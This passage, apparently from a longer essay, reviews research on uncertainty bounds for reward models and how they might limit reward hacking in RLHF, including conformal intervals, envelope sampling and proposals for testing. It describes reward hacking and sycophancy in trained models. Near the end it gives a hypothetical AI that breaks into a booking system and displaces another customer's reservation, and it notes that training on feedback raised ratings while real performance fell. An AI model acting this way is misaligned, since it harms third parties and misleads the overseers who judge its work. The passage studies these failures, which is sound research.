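Researchers can check a range by comparing it with preferences that the reward model hasn't seen. *RewardUQ* (2026) did this for four methods. Two train several variants of part of a reward model, one switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score changes, and one calculates a bell curve for the weights of the final layer. Each method gives a score and an uncertainty, which the researchers used to form a lower and an upper bound.

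The bounds on two scores imply bounds on how often people prefer one answer to the other. If the intervals are [1, 3] and [0, 2], the first answer's lead could be anywhere from −1 to 3, so between 27% and 95% of people should prefer it. The researchers grouped many such predictions and compared the average bounds with the actual frequencies. For the two model sizes they examined most closely, the bounds were wrong by less than one percentage point on average.

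A method that always predicted "between 0% and 100%" would have no error by that measure, so *RewardUQ* also used a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the two intervals don't overlap. No method scored best everywhere. The starting model made a large difference, and the two methods that keep that model fixed did much better when it had already been trained to judge answers. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The researchers deliberately didn't train a language model against any of these bounds, so the results don't include the effect of a search.

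Conformal prediction adjusts the width of the intervals until they contain the true value at a chosen rate. Suppose developers set aside 99 answers with known ratings. For each answer, they calculate how wide the interval must be to include the rating, and they then use the 90th smallest of these widths for new answers. If a new answer comes from the same source as the 99, the width it needs is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 widths, so its interval will contain the true rating at least 90% of the time. This holds whatever the distribution of the errors.

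Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built such intervals from a reward model that predicts several points of the distribution of ratings. They tested it on three collections of rated answers by selecting the half with the narrowest intervals and measuring how well the predictions matched the ratings there, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Collection | Random half | Best earlier method | Pan and colleagues |
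|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Narrow intervals were thus a good sign of accurate predictions, though the improvement over the best earlier method was small on the first two collections. The intended use is in a training method that has a language model write a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a padded answer wrongly gets 20 points and raises the average of four answers to 9. A good answer with 8 points then counts as below average, so training discourages it. Their method multiplies the effect of each answer by

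S / (S + N),

where S is the estimated variance of the real differences within the group and N is the variance implied by the width of that answer's interval. If S is 4, an answer with N = 1 keeps 80% of its effect and one with N = 36 keeps 10%.

Unlike a worst-case rule, this weakens training in both directions. If the reward model gives a harmful answer a low score with high uncertainty, training does less to discourage that answer. The abstract says the method reduces reward hacking, but the reported experiments only test predictions on existing data. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests during training to later work, and they acknowledge that training may move the answers so far from the calibration data that the intervals become unreliable. Even without such a shift, the 90% coverage is an average over all answers, and a search may favour those in the remaining 10%.

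### Bounds that depend on a model of the reward

Other methods calculate a bound from statistical theory. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) replaces the estimated reward in best-of-n sampling with a lower confidence bound. The bound reaches its stated reliability only as the preference data grows without limit, so it is approximate for any real dataset.

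*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) plans for the worst reward function in a set that fits the data and connects this to a penalty that developers can apply during training. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which a fixed program extracts from each answer. The reward functions in the set differ only in their weights. If the features don't distinguish a real reservation from a faked one, every reward function in the set gives both the same value. The classifier in the Lavaland experiment caused a similar problem when it mislabelled lava. Eisenstein and colleagues raised this objection to earlier methods of this kind, which account for having too few comparisons but not for what the underlying language model failed to represent.

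*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking (2026)* reduces a reward when the members of an ensemble of reward models disagree, and also when human raters vary widely in their estimates. Disagreement among raters may reveal a doubtful answer even if the reward models agree about it. But raters can also disagree because they want different things, and then the discount would steer the system away from anything controversial, even though no one's rating was necessarily mistaken.

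### Collecting labels where the search will go

Every method that calibrates a range on ordinary answers must assume that training will produce similar answers. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (October 2026), Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues proposed choosing the calibration data to account for the search that training performs. In their setting, developers have a cheap automated judge and can afford a limited number of expert labels, which they use to correct the judge before training a language model against it.

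A simplified case shows why checking a judge on ordinary samples fails. Suppose a language model gives a good answer 99% of the time and otherwise gives one of 1,000 equally likely bad answers. The good answer is worth 0 and each bad answer is worth −1. The judge correctly scores the good answer 0 but scores every bad answer 1. On the model's ordinary output the judge looks accurate, with an average squared error of 0.04. Yet training against it with λ = 0.1 raises the share of bad answers from 1% to 99.6%.

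Suppose each expert label corrects the judge's score for only one answer. The paper's theorem implies that after 186,000 labels on ordinary output, there is at least a 95% chance that the trained model would still give bad answers at least 73% of the time. About 20,000 labels on a better-chosen sample are enough for a 95% chance of reducing bad answers to fewer than one in a million.

Dandapanthula and colleagues choose that sample by considering every reward function within a set distance of the judge. For each answer, they take the highest probability that training on any of those functions would give it, then rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. They call this distribution the envelope. To draw from it, developers can train a temporary model against the uncorrected judge and keep its rarer answers more often than its common ones.

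The reason for using the envelope is a limit on regret, which here means how much worse the final model does than one trained on the true reward, after subtracting the training penalty from both:

regret ≤ (1/(2λ)) × C × (variance of the judge's remaining error on the labelled distribution).

C is the largest factor by which training on any of the reward functions could make an answer more common than it is in that distribution. If an answer could become 1,000 times as common, C is at least 1,000, and a small measured error guarantees little. The envelope makes C as small as possible. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while ordinary samples left it in place.

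The method still begins with a range. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that the true reward and the corrected judge both lie within a set distance of the original judge, which they say typically can't be verified. If the judge's error is larger than that distance, the envelope may give too little weight to the answers that most need a label. But this error is easier to discover than a shared error in an ensemble, because experts look at answers that the search favours.

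### What would show that a range can be trusted

Labels help only if they are correct. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) gives an example in which a user asks an AI for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The AI breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's reservation. The user sees only that she has a table, and approves. Five reward models trained on such approvals would agree with each other, and calibrating them against more approvals would narrow their intervals around the wrong value. Dragan also describes research in which training on human feedback raised people's ratings while actual performance fell, because the answers had become harder to evaluate.

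A convincing test would therefore check the lower bounds on the answers that training produces, using evidence more reliable than the ratings that set the bounds. Researchers could fix the bounds in advance, train language models against them with several values of λ, and count how often the resulting answers were worth less than their bound. They would begin with tasks where someone can check the facts, such as code that must pass hidden tests or a reservation that the restaurant can explain. If the bounds failed more often as λ fell, good calibration on ordinary answers would be weak evidence that the bounds hold for the trained models' answers.

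Researchers can test for common failures with a manageable number of checks. If 59 randomly chosen answers all meet their bounds, researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such answers fail, and 299 would support a limit of 1%. Showing that disasters are rarer still would take far more checks. As in tests of side effects, researchers would also have to measure how much useful work the system did. A more capable language model may find errors that an earlier one missed, so they would have to repeat the test for each new model.

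Human values are harder to check than code. The employer could work with a reorganised copy of her archive for a month and then report what the change was worth to her. This would reveal a missing v3 before the original folders were gone, but only if she needed it within the month. If her idea of a good archive changes during the month, the designers will also have to decide whether her earlier or later opinion is the true value the range should contain.
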